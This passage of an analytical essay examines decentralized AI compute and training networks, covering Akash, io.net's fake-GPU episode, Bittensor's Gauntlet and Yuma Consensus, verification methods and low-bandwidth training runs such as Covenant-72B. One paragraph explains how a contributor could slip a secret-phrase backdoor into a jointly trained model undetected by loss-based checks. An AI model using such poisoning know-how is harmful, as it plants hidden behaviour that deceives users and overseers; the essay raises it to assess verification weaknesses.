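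Whether a job counts as large depends on how many suitable machines are free. In mid-2026 Akash had about 130 idle GPUs. A job that needed 104 of them, 80% of the idle stock, would have failed if the owners of 27 had refused it. The number of suitable GPUs can be much smaller than the number idle. Murty (2024), in a proposal to Akash, observed that users frequently get no bids even from providers with enough GPUs, because too few of them are in a single machine. Even a fairly small job can therefore be easy to block if it needs rare hardware. If only five providers have that hardware, and each independently refuses with probability 0.9, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

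A refusal probability of 0.9 is too high for most jobs, and for a job that looks ordinary the real figure is probably close to zero. Providers bid automatically and learn what they are hosting only afterwards, if they check. They also lose income when they refuse, and they may not find another customer on a network where half the GPUs are idle.

### When providers refuse together, and when new ones arrive

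The assumption that providers refuse independently matters even more than the probability that each one refuses. Providers are subject to the same laws, run the same software and read the same news. If there is a 5% chance that a common event, such as a court order or a shared blocklist, makes all of them refuse, the chance that no provider will host a small job is slightly above 5%, nearly 2,000 times the figure for independent refusals.

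Correlated refusals can block small jobs, but they give power to whoever can cause them, so the network can lose much of its decentralization. If every provider installs the same list of banned software, the person who maintains the list can refuse jobs for all of them. A large supplier has similar power. If Overclock Labs could choose which jobs ran on 120 of Akash's 249 GPUs, it could by itself block any job that needed more than 129.

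New entrants make it harder to block a job by refusing it. Suppose a job needs 80 units out of 100 and the owners of 25 refuse, leaving 75. The customer then needs only five more units, and on a permissionless network nobody can keep newcomers out. The customer could raise the price until someone joined, or supply the five units personally. Whether a refusal blocks the job therefore also depends on machines that have not yet joined the network.

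How quickly those machines could join depends on the market for chips. *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April 2026 that half the cloud providers SemiAnalysis had asked for 64 Nvidia H100 or H200 GPUs were completely sold out. A refusal that kept 64 such chips out of a job would have been hard to get around that month, but when chips are plentiful it might delay the job by only a day.

### Nvidia and the services off the chain

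Every GPU model that Overclock Labs lists in its proposal is made by Nvidia. The company had planned to add Nvidia's newer B200s but postponed this because supply was limited and prices were high. Nvidia has no role in an individual lease, but its decisions about whom to supply affect which providers can enter and expand. This gives it considerable influence, because new entrants are the network's main remedy when existing providers refuse a job.

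Large owners of power and buildings can also choose other buyers. Many Bitcoin miners, whom proponents cite as proof that tokens can attract hardware on a vast scale, have been turning to conventional AI contracts. Cambridge Judge Business School lists a $9.7 billion contract between the miner IREN and Microsoft, and a $5.5 billion lease that Cipher Mining signed with Amazon's cloud business. Akash's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was running at about $1 million a year, so a miner with a suitable site had an obvious reason to prefer a large cloud company.

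An Akash job also relies on several services that the blockchain doesn't run. The provider has to download the container from wherever the customer stored it, so a storage company that deletes the file can prevent the job from starting. Converting between AKT and dollars requires an outside price feed, which Akash gets from Pyth, according to TokenPost. Customers who pay by credit card depend on the card company. Customers of AkashML, a service for running open models on Akash, may reach it through OpenRouter, which directs requests to many AI providers. Most of these companies could turn a customer away, but a determined customer could usually find a substitute.

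### Whether the decentralization is partly an appearance

The marketplace is arguably a conventional cloud with a different method of billing, because the AI runs off the blockchain and the customer still has to trust whoever operates the server. The remaining difference is that the customer can choose among about 60 operators under common rules, and if one refuses a job, another can take it. That helps a customer who fears being cut off, but it falls well short of the promise that no single party will control AI.

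Akash's main answer to the concentration of supply is Homenode, which opened for early access in February 2026. It lets a person join as a provider with one powerful machine at home. Providers previously needed specialized expertise and several servers, according to Akash Network's *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices*. Javed argues that Homenode also makes the network harder to knock out. She points to attacks on data centers in the Persian Gulf and says that if a data center there were hit, machines in Seoul and Frankfurt would keep running.

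This is a fair reply about outages, and homes in many countries would also be harder for one landlord or government to shut down. But Homenode's first three supported GPUs were all made by Nvidia, and Akash designed the program for running models, mostly in small jobs that fit on one or a few GPUs. Adding hosts makes it less likely that every host will refuse such a job. Even if 1,000 homes each independently refused 99% of the time, the chance that all of them refused would be only about 1 in 23,000.

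## Checking and paying for strangers' work

A customer who rents a processor on Akash will soon notice if it doesn't work, and can close the lease. A network that pays contributors in newly created tokens may have no such customer. Someone else then has to check whether a stranger's machine exists, whether it did the work and whether the work was any good. Whoever makes those judgments largely decides who gets paid.

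### The missing processors at io.net

In April 2024, shortly before io.net was due to launch its token, the network appeared to have more than half a million machines. Many people expected an "airdrop", a giveaway of tokens to those who had connected machines. On 27 April the former pharmaceutical executive Martin Shkreli posted four conflicting counts of the machines, which Chainspot reproduced. The highest was 564,306, but he had counted 11,107 by hand on the network's public listing and found 7,648 when he tried to rent some.

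Ahmad Shadid, io.net's founder and chief executive, replied with a post-mortem. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes him describing "an enormous spike of ~1.8M fake GPUs" that had tried to connect. He called this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, some people sold virtual GPUs to people hoping to claim the airdrop, and others used leaked user IDs to make nonexistent machines appear on the public listing. The company ran tests and counted 120,000 "verified" machines, but people had gamed that count too. Shadid's final figure was about 12,000.

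If he was right, only about 2% of the advertised machines were real and usable, as were only a tenth of those that had passed the company's first tests. Shadid had an interest in blaming attackers rather than his company's weak checks, and one of his executives hinted that Shkreli was planning a rival product. Still, Shkreli's hand count was close to the figure io.net eventually gave.

io.net already had one way of catching fakes. Notes of a question session in IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, written while the company still expected to launch its token at the end of April, describe sending heavy jobs to suspected fakes, which failed because they had no processor behind them. The company's current method, which io.net's *Proof-of-Work* explains, gives each machine a puzzle every hour and checks its memory. This can load the machine for up to 15 minutes of the hour. It is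 decent evidence that the machine exists and is about as fast as its owner claims, but it doesn't establish that the machine ran a customer's job correctly. io.net's *Business technical* argued that it didn't need to, because customers rent by the hour and the network only has to prove that the GPU was fully committed to them for that time.

### When cheating pays

A little arithmetic explains why weak checks attract so many cheats. Suppose a contributor earns a reward *r* for a job that costs *c* to do honestly. A cheat saves the whole cost, but with probability *p* someone catches him, and he then loses the reward and a deposit *d*. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

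*p* × (*r* + *d*) ≥ *c*.

If a job pays 10 and costs 8 to do, a network that takes no deposit has to catch at least 80% of cheats to keep cheating from paying better than honest work. If cheats who are caught also lose a deposit of 90, it needs to catch only 8%. An ordinary employer can also rely on reputation, but on a permissionless network someone who is caught can return under another name. The network therefore needs either frequent checks or large deposits, and large deposits keep out people without much money.

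### How Gauntlet chooses whose work to use

Checking is harder when contributors train a model together, because each may use different data and there is no single correct answer to compare with. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced Gauntlet, a system that tests whether each contribution improves the model. Most of them worked for Templar, which built Gauntlet, and one worked for the Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor. Templar's team, by then called Covenant AI, later used Gauntlet to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model.

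The system depends on the model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. One round goes roughly as follows:

1. Each contributor trains a copy of the model, partly on data that the rules assign to that contributor alone. The contributor then uploads a pseudo-gradient, the change that this training made to the model.
2. A validator runs quick checks. The upload must arrive on time and in the right format, and the contributor's copy of the model must be close to the validator's. In the 2025 version, each failure multiplied part of the contributor's score by 0.75, so four in a row cut it by about two-thirds.
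3. For a random sample of contributors, the validator measures the loss before and after applying a scaled-down version of the change. If *L* is the loss, *θ* the model, *Δ* the change, *β* the scaling factor and *D* a random batch of data, the score is *L*(*θ*, *D*) − *L*(*θ* − *βΔ*, *D*). If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the contributor scores 0.002.
4. The validator repeats the test on the contributor's assigned data. Someone who really trained on it should improve the model more there than on random data. Someone who copied another person's upload should show no such difference.
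5. The validator updates a running ranking, much like the ratings of chess players. Raw scores jump around from round to round, but the order of the contributors is steadier.
6. The validator publishes a list of the top contributors. Everyone downloads their changes, averages them and applies the result.

Contributors apply the average on their own machines, so they could in principle ignore the validator's list. But a contributor who used a different list would get a different model, fail the check in step 2 and lose income. In the 2025 version, the validator with the most stake supplied both the list and the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed. Lidin and colleagues called this a simplification and thought later versions could distribute the task.

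*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) still describes a validator that selects the contributors and broadcasts its choice. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors could submit work, but the validator decided whether to use it. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted work in each round and the validator accepted 16.9 of them, with a cap of 20. Other participants can read the uploads, so they could rescore them and expose an unfair choice. They would then have to persuade the validator to change it, or persuade everyone else to follow a different validator.

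The payment rule also favors large contributors. In the 2025 version, the validator subtracted the lowest score from everyone's score and squared the result before dividing up the rewards. A contributor whose remaining score was twice another's earned four times as much. The rule was meant to get someone with ten GPUs to submit one good contribution instead of ten poor ones. This is sensible engineering, but it gives a person with a single GPU less reason to join.

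The published tests of Gauntlet are fairly limited. A simulation compared three contributors: an ordinary one, one that processed twice as much data and one whose model was three rounds out of date. Gauntlet's ranking separated them well, but the simulation didn't include a clever adversary. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious work could go undetected or do damage before the validator reacts. They limit the damage by scaling the contributions so that no single one dominates the average.

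The hidden loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about would be especially hard to catch this way. A contributor could train on the assigned data but add a few examples that teach the model to behave differently when it sees a secret phrase. The loss on ordinary text would still fall, so the contribution might well pass the check. Averaging it with 16 others would dilute the effect, though perhaps not enough if the contributor did this for many rounds.

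### Yuma Consensus

A Bittensor subnet can have many validators, and they will often disagree about how good a contributor's work is. Yuma Consensus is the procedure that turns their scores into payments. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the contributors. For each contributor, the blockchain then finds the highest score that validators with enough stake are willing to support. In the formula in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the accepted score for contributor *j* is

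*W̄ⱼ* = the largest *w* for which Σᵢ *Sᵢ* · [*Wᵢⱼ* ≥ *w*] ≥ *κ*.

Here *Sᵢ* is validator *i*'s share of the active stake and *Wᵢⱼ* is the score that validator *i* gives contributor *j*. The square bracket equals 1 if the score is at least *w* and 0 otherwise. The threshold *κ* (kappa) is half the stake by default. The blockchain reduces any score above the accepted score to that score and leaves lower scores unchanged.

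Suppose three validators have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the stake, and they score contributor A at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. All of the stake supports a score of 0.1, but at most 0.4 supports any higher score. That is below the threshold, so the accepted score is 0.1. The largest staker has set A's score, even though the other two validators thought the work was excellent.

The effect on payments is clearer with a second contributor, B, who gets the rest of each validator's score.

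| | Stake | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Validator 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Validator 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Accepted score | | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of contributors' pay | | 14% | 86% |
| Share if the network used a stake-weighted average | | 38% | 62% |

Validators' pay depends on how closely their scores match the accepted ones. Under the default rules, if these scores persisted, validator 1 would earn about 83% of the validators' rewards with 60% of the stake, leaving about 17% for the other two. If everyone staked what they earned, validator 1's share of the stake would grow. Dissenting validators therefore have a financial reason to copy the majority's scores, whatever they think of the work.

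This design is useful when a minority of the stake is dishonest. If validators 2 and 3 are cheats and A is their friend, whose work is worthless, the same calculation stops them from paying A 38% of the rewards. But the formula gives the same result when validator 1 is the cheat. Bittensor explicitly assumes that the majority of the stake is honest, so the value of its guarantee depends heavily on how concentrated the stake is.

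When quality is hard to judge, an honest majority must produce more than its share of the useful work to keep its stake. In Bittensor's simulations of a network with 512 participants, honest validators began with 60% of the stake. If validators on the same side all gave identical scores, the honest side had to produce 60% of the useful work to keep that share. When scores varied by 40% of their average, it had to produce 73%.

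According to Bittensor's *kappa*, a subnet's owner can't change the threshold; only the network's central governance can. A lower threshold would let a smaller group of stakers set the accepted scores. If it were raised to 0.7, validator 1 could no longer push B's accepted score up to 0.9 alone, but it could still hold A's down to 0.1.

### How new tokens reach a subnet

Yuma Consensus divides rewards within a subnet, and a separate rule divides newly created tokens, called emission, among the subnets. The network now creates 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 a day, according to Bittensor's *Emissions*. Before February 2025, the root network, a body of large validators, set the percentage of emission each subnet received. According to an earlier version of *Emissions*, it divided one TAO per block among 32 subnets.

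In February 2025 an upgrade called dynamic TAO gave each subnet its own token, known generically as alpha. People buy alpha with TAO from an automated pool, which sets the price. Subnets whose tokens people wanted to hold were meant to get more of the emission, so investors would take over from the root network in deciding how to divide it. The exact rule has changed several times since.

| Period | What determines a subnet's share of new TAO |
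|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | The root network's allocation |
| February to November 2025 | The average recent price of its token |
| November 2025 to May 2026 | TAO flowing into its token minus TAO flowing out |
| May to June 2026 | The same flow, less the network's own subsidies |
| From June 2026 | Price again |
| From July 2026 | Price, with a sharp reduction for low-ranked subnets |

The dates for the flow rules come from Bittensor's *Emission* and Taostats' *Tao Flow & Net Tao Flow*. People found ways to exploit those rules. TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* describes how someone with several subnets could buy one subnet's token to boost its emission, then sell it all and move the money to the next. By the time they returned to the first subnet, their earlier sales counted for little in its average.

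The July 2026 rule addresses a different complaint. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) says that subnets nobody used were still collecting a share of the new TAO in every block. The rule compares each subnet's share with a midpoint. A subnet at the midpoint keeps half of its share, one at half the midpoint keeps 11%, and one at twice the midpoint keeps 89%. The network then rescales the results to add up to 100%. By default the midpoint is the share of the 32nd-ranked subnet, but on 27 July it was that of the 18th of 126, according to Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)*. The largest recipient, Chutes, was getting about a sixth of all new TAO.

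This TAO goes into the subnet's pool, where it supports the price of alpha. The network pays the subnet's participants in newly created alpha. By default, 18% goes to the subnet's owner, 41% to contributors, and 41% to validators and the people who stake with them. A contributor's income therefore depends on the validators' scores and on what investors will pay for alpha. Those investors may care little about the quality of the work.

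Dynamic TAO also changed who has influence inside a subnet. A validator's stake weight is now its alpha plus 0.18 times its TAO. A validator with 10,000 TAO and no alpha has a weight of 1,800, less than one with 2,000 alpha and no TAO. At the price that Bittensor's documentation gives for a subnet called Targon, 2,000 alpha would cost only about 113 TAO. A majority would cost far more, because a large purchase pushes up the price, but capturing one subnet is probably much cheaper than capturing the whole network.

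The owner has an advantage because it can stake its 18% cut, which adds to its weight after every payout. The blockchain also discards the scores that validators give themselves, except the owner's.

The change took the allocation away from a small group of validators and opened it to anyone with money, but it is still a vote weighted by wealth, and people can still override it. A separate switch can cut a subnet's share of new TAO to zero, whatever the subnet's price. Boorghani's *Bittensor Cleans House*, a repost, reports that Bittensor's co-founder Const announced a pause in emission to more than 50 subnets that paid no contributors or lacked working code.

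### Other ways to check a computation

Gauntlet estimates whether work was useful. Several other methods are meant to prove that a machine did a particular computation correctly, so users can rely less on a validator's opinion.

| Method | What it establishes | Cost | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | A contribution improved the model on sampled data | A few test runs per sampled contributor | The validator that scores and selects |
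| Recomputation with dispute resolution (Verde) | A provider ran the agreed program | At least one repeat of the whole job | At least one of the providers, and a referee |
| Fingerprints of model activations (TOPLOC) | The promised model processed the text | Up to 100 times faster than producing the text | Whoever does the checking |
| Secure hardware | A particular program ran unaltered on a protected chip | Usually modest, but only some chips support it | The chip's manufacturer |
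| Zero-knowledge proof | The output follows from the program and the input | Cheap to check but very expensive to produce | Nobody, if the cryptography and the software are sound |

Gensyn's Verde has two or more providers run the same job. If their results match, the user accepts them. If they differ, a referee finds the first step where the providers disagreed by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, which takes about 20 comparisons for a job with a million steps. The referee then narrows the dispute to a single operation within that step and recomputes only that operation. One honest provider is enough to expose dishonest ones, but if all the providers collude, the user will accept a false result.

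This works only if honest machines get exactly the same answer, and different GPUs often don't. Each GPU rounds its results and may add numbers in a different order, so small discrepancies appear and grow over a long training run. Verde fixes the order of operations. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* instead trains at higher precision and shares some of the rounding decisions. Its method reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU, but only for models of up to 117 million parameters, and Covenant-72B is about 600 times larger than that.

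Lidin and colleagues also object that exact recomputation would reject work from a contributor who uses more data than the instructions require, even though the extra data may improve the model. Gauntlet rewards such work, but has to rely on a validator's measurements.

Prime Intellect's TOPLOC checks the output of a finished model rather than a whole training run. A model produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of them with the answer, and a checker with the same model recomputes the activations and compares. The check is fast because the checker can process the whole answer at once, while the provider had to produce it piece by piece. The comparison can expose a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, but a provider might still write the answer with a small model and then run the promised model over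 it once to get a valid fingerprint.

The secure hardware used in confidential computing can also issue a signed certificate of what ran. The user must trust the manufacturer's design and keys, which is a concern in a field that already depends heavily on Nvidia. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this dependence by letting a provider prove mathematically that it did a computation without revealing its secrets. Allen and colleagues note that checking such a proof usually takes much less computation than repeating the work. Producing one for the training of a large model still takes far too much computation to be practical.

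For now, people use such proofs for smaller claims. Invezz's *io.net partners with NovaNet to launch zero knowledge proofs* (2024) describes a plan to prove that a GPU meets its advertised specifications. Such a proof would have been useful in April 2024, but it would not verify what the GPU does afterwards.

### Whether any of these methods checks what the work is for

None of these methods checks whether the work is harmful. Allen and colleagues describe the guarantee as assurance that an output came from running a given program on a given input. A program that designs a weapon can meet that standard as well as one that designs a vaccine. Gauntlet would reward a contributor for improving a dangerous model, as long as the contribution lowered the model's loss.

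These methods could still help enforce a rule about what computation may be used for, if someone else wrote one. If a law allowed only certain models to run, a certificate from secure hardware could show that a provider had complied. Buterin's proposal for weekly approvals relies on hardware in a similar way. But these schemes need an authority to decide what is allowed, and the open networks were built partly to avoid one.

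On Bittensor, the closest substitute is the validators' judgment. Those with more than half of a subnet's active stake could stop payment for work they considered dangerous, but they could also stop payment to a competitor.

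## Training one model over internet connections

A contributor must produce a useful update before it can earn anything from a validator, and when the model is large, most of the difficulty is in moving data. Chips in a data center exchange hundreds of gigabits per second, thousands of times more than the 60 or so megabits per second (Mb/s) that a typical home connection uploads. Engineers have found several ways to train over slow connections, and their choices affect who can join a training run and who controls it.

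### Why the usual method fails

In ordinary training, all the copies of the model exchange their adjustments after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion text tokens. (A text token is a short piece of text and has nothing to do with blockchain tokens.)

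1. Each step uses about 63 million text tokens, so the run takes about 235,000 steps.
2. At 32 bits per parameter, sending and receiving one full set of adjustments comes to 2 × 671 billion × 32, or about 43 trillion bits.
3. At 60 Mb/s, this takes a little over eight days.
4. Repeating it 235,000 times takes more than 5,000 years.

Adding machines wouldn't help, because each has to send and receive the full set. Over the same connection, the largest model that could synchronize in under ten minutes has about 600 million parameters.

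### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues proposed a method called DiLoCo, in which the machines synchronize only occasionally. A "node" here is a site that holds one full copy of the model, and it may contain many GPUs. A round works like this:

1. Every node starts from the same model, *θ*, and takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own data. These are the inner steps.
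2. Node *r* subtracts its new model from the old one. The result, *Δᵣ* = *θ* − *θᵣ*, is its pseudo-gradient.
3. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients.
4. They all apply the average to the shared model, along with some momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. This is the outer step.

Epoch AI reports that the method worked with up to 500 inner steps with little loss of quality. In the example above, 500 inner steps would cut 5,000 years to about eleven, and sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32 would cut that to under three. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while the GPUs keep working.

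The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them tends to produce a somewhat worse model than synchronizing them at every step. Every node still needs enough memory for the whole model, so someone with a single gaming card can't take part once the model is large.

### Sending only the largest changes

Most of the values in a pseudo-gradient are small, so a node can save a lot of traffic by sending only the largest. But small changes in a consistent direction may then never get through. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) address this in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* with error feedback, in which each node records what it hasn't sent and adds it to the next round. Two of the four researchers work for Covenant AI, which used their method, SparseLoCo, to train Covenant-72B.

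After its inner steps, node *r* does the following:

- *aᵣ* = *β eᵣ* + *Δᵣ* (add the unsent remainder, *eᵣ*, to the new change)
- *Δ̂ᵣ* = *Q*(Top-*k*(*aᵣ*)) (keep the *k* largest values and round them to a few bits)
- *eᵣ* ← *aᵣ* − *Δ̂ᵣ* (store whatever it did not send)

Every node then averages the compressed changes from all *R* nodes and updates its model:

- *θ* ← *θ* − *α* · (1/*R*) Σᵣ *Δ̂ᵣ*

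Here *α* sets the size of the outer step, and *β*, usually 0.95, makes old remainders fade slowly. Suppose one parameter changes by 0.1 every round, which is too little to be sent. Its stored value grows from 0.1 to 0.195, then 0.285, then 0.371. Eventually it will probably be among the largest values, and the node will send it.

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods by training a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion text tokens across eight nodes. Lower loss is better. The last column is the size of one message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

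| Method | Final loss | Size of one message | Exchanges | Total sent per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | about 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo, 15 inner steps | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | about 84 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 15 inner steps | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | about 2.8 GB |

SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training while sending about 900 times less data. It also beat DiLoCo, which sends every value, probably because the stored remainder has the same effect as DiLoCo's momentum, since DiLoCo's loss rises to 2.87 without momentum. The choice of values to send matters a lot, as the loss was 2.98 when nodes sent the same number of values chosen at random.

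Covenant-72B used a more compressed version. Its software divided the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sent the 64 largest from each block. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 for its position in the block (2¹² = 4,096). A block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, or 0.22 bits per parameter, about 146 times less than the 32 bits per parameter of an uncompressed update. The nodes also took 30 inner steps between exchanges, so each node uploaded roughly 4,400 times less than if it had sent 32-bit updates at every step.

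### Whether an exchange could take 70 seconds

Lidin and colleagues report that a round of Covenant-72B's training took 20 minutes of computation and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time. They assume that no node downloaded faster than 500 Mb/s or uploaded faster than 110 Mb/s, and describe the links as ordinary internet connections.

The figures are inconsistent. At 0.22 bits per parameter, an update for 72.7 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 145 seconds to upload at 110 Mb/s. Downloads take longer because each node needs every other node's update. With 20 nodes, that is 19 updates, or about 38 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mb/s.

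Lidin and colleagues state the limits per node, and neither they nor Sarfi and colleagues mention a limit per GPU. Sarfi and colleagues describe the 70 seconds as a measurement from a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, in which "the test node" stayed within both limits. If the limits applied to each GPU instead, a node with eight of them could upload its update in 18 seconds and download the others in 76, which is close to the reported time, particularly as most rounds had fewer than 20 contributors.

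Better compression doesn't resolve the conflict either. Even with a theoretically perfect encoding of the positions, the upload would take 97 seconds. If the test sent fewer values than the real run, that might explain the upload time, but probably not the download time. An earlier test with an 8-billion-parameter model has the same problem. It reportedly took 12 seconds, but at Covenant-72B's compression the downloads alone would have taken about 49.

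The simplest guess is that the nodes had much faster connections than stated. Downloading 38 gigabytes in 70 seconds requires more than 4 gigabits per second, which is easy for a data center but faster than most home connections. If the stated limits are right and the 70 seconds is wrong, the GPUs were busy only about 62% of the time. Until someone publishes the traffic logs, the 94.5% figure is poor evidence of what contributors with 500 Mb/s connections could achieve.

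Contributors shared their updates through Cloudflare's storage service, R2. Each contributor uploaded one copy to its own storage account and posted the access details on the blockchain so the others could download it. Without such a service, each contributor might have had to send its update up to 19 times. The run therefore depended on one company, which could have interrupted it by closing the accounts. R2 uses a common storage format, so the organizers could probably have moved to another provider, though perhaps not quickly.

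### Splitting the layers across machines

A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, and different machines can hold different layers. This lets a person with one gaming graphics card help train a model far too large for that card. The machines send activations (the results of each group of layers) forward through the sequence and send corrections to those activations back.

SWARM, a 2023 method of this kind, was used in the half-speed training run that Long cited to defend home connections. It benefits from what its developers call the square-cube law. Epoch AI explains that doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the amount of data the machines have to send but quadruples the amount of computation. Slow connections therefore matter less as models grow.

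Pluralis has taken this furthest. It trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers in 2025, and Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a second public run, which produced Pluralis-8B. Agora divides the model into seven stages, each held by many interchangeable machines called workers. Programs called trainers, which need no GPU, direct the work:

1. A trainer sends a piece of text to a worker in the first stage and gets back its activations.
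2. It passes these to a worker in the next stage, favoring fast machines and skipping ones that have failed.
3. After the last stage has measured the error, the trainer goes back through the same workers in reverse, and each works out how its own layers should change.
4. When a stage has processed enough text, its workers update their layers.
5. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage average 5% of their parameters, a different 5% each time, so that their copies stay close.

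Pluralis also restricts the activations so that about 51 numbers can represent 5,120. Contributors still needed a connection of at least 200 Mb/s with a round-trip delay of at most 80 milliseconds.

Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes took part, most of them consumer GPUs. The run continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. It processed 63% as much text as a centralized set of H100s with the same computing power, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power to match their speed. In smaller tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training still worked when some machines were up to ten times as fast as others, but it got worse when less than about 85% of the expected data reached the averaging step.

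Avraham and colleagues also argue that larger models will be easier to train this way, for the reason SWARM's developers gave. Their design limits that benefit somewhat, because if organizers add stages to fit a larger model, each piece of text makes more trips back to the trainer. Delay already constrained the public run more than bandwidth did.

Pluralis calls the run permissionless, and strangers could join, but only through a Pluralis service called the Authorizer. It tested their hardware and connection, checked that they were running unmodified software and assigned them to a stage. Contributors could hold only the middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last, and only its machines did the averaging. The Authorizer also issued short-lived credentials, so Pluralis could remove a contributor by not renewing theirs.

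Hundreds of people supplied the GPUs, but Pluralis kept authority over them. By the test used here, it could have stopped the run alone by switching off the first stage. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and that they hope to remove the need for central coordination. They had practical reasons for the design, since a worker that drops out while results are being averaged spoils part of the average for everyone.

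### Spreading out reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from text, developers often improve its reasoning by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computation, but the machines doing it don't need to communicate with one another. Each machine needs a recent copy of the model and sends back text, which is far smaller than the model.

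Prime Intellect used this division of labor for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described at the end of 2025 as the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run. More than 800 nodes wrote attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, and a smaller set of training nodes used those attempts to update it. The writing nodes could use a version of the model that was several steps out of date, so no node had to wait for the latest copy. Prime Intellect also discarded groups of attempts that were all equally good or bad, because the model can't learn anything from them. The writing nodes used four times as much compute as the training nodes.

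By that measure, scattered machines did about 80% of the work. But only the training nodes changed the model, and whoever wrote the scoring program decided what counted as a good attempt. Anyone supplying the scattered machines could leave but could not decide what the model learned. Prime Intellect trained its next model, the larger INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

Each writer still has to download new versions of the model. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, a crypto news item that relays the company's own claims, describes a system called PULSE that sends only the parameters that have changed. It reportedly shrinks each update from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes without losing information. At 200 Mb/s, the smaller update would download in about four seconds instead of more than nine minutes.

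### The training runs compared

Volunteers were training models together before any of these companies existed in their present form. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 run in which volunteers with consumer hardware did in 22 days what would have taken a standard eight-GPU server over three months. The organizers kept a list of approved participants and assumed their work was correct. The table covers the main runs since then that trained a model from scratch. The scores are percentages of correct answers on ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

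| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Text tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | about 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Who could join | Approved contributors | Approved contributors | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone who passed Pluralis's checks |
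| Participants | Up to 14 nodes (112 H100s) | – | 16.9 contributors in an average round | 330 contributor nodes in total |
| Efficiency | GPUs busy 82% of the time | – | GPUs busy 94.5% of the time (disputable) | 63% of a centralized run's output |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | – |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | – |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | – |

The first three sets of scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all three models in nearly the same way. Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B's training loss was close to that of a centralized reference run.

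Covenant-72B is clearly the best of the three models with scores. Consilience's 24.2% on MMLU is no better than guessing, since each question has four possible answers, though that score is from the first run of a continuing project. Covenant-72B also comes closest to open admission at a large scale, but each participant still needed at least eight B200 GPUs, which is a data-center server. If nobody brought more than the minimum, the average round used about 135 of these GPUs.

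Lidin and colleagues count 70 participants over the whole run, which they regard as a lower bound because a blockchain identity can change hands. But one person can hold several identities, so there could be fewer than 70 independent people.

The amount of training text is probably an estimate as well. *Checkpoint one* explains that Templar's system can't count tokens exactly, because contributors send only pseudo-gradients. Multiplying Covenant-72B's average number of contributors by the planned batch size and the number of steps gives about 1.23 trillion tokens, roughly 12% more than the reported total.

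### How good Covenant-72B is

Lidin and colleagues compare the model mainly with two others trained in ordinary clusters, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023 and LLM360's 65-billion-parameter K2 from 2024. Both were old by AI standards when the Covenant report came out in March 2026.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | about 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
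| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

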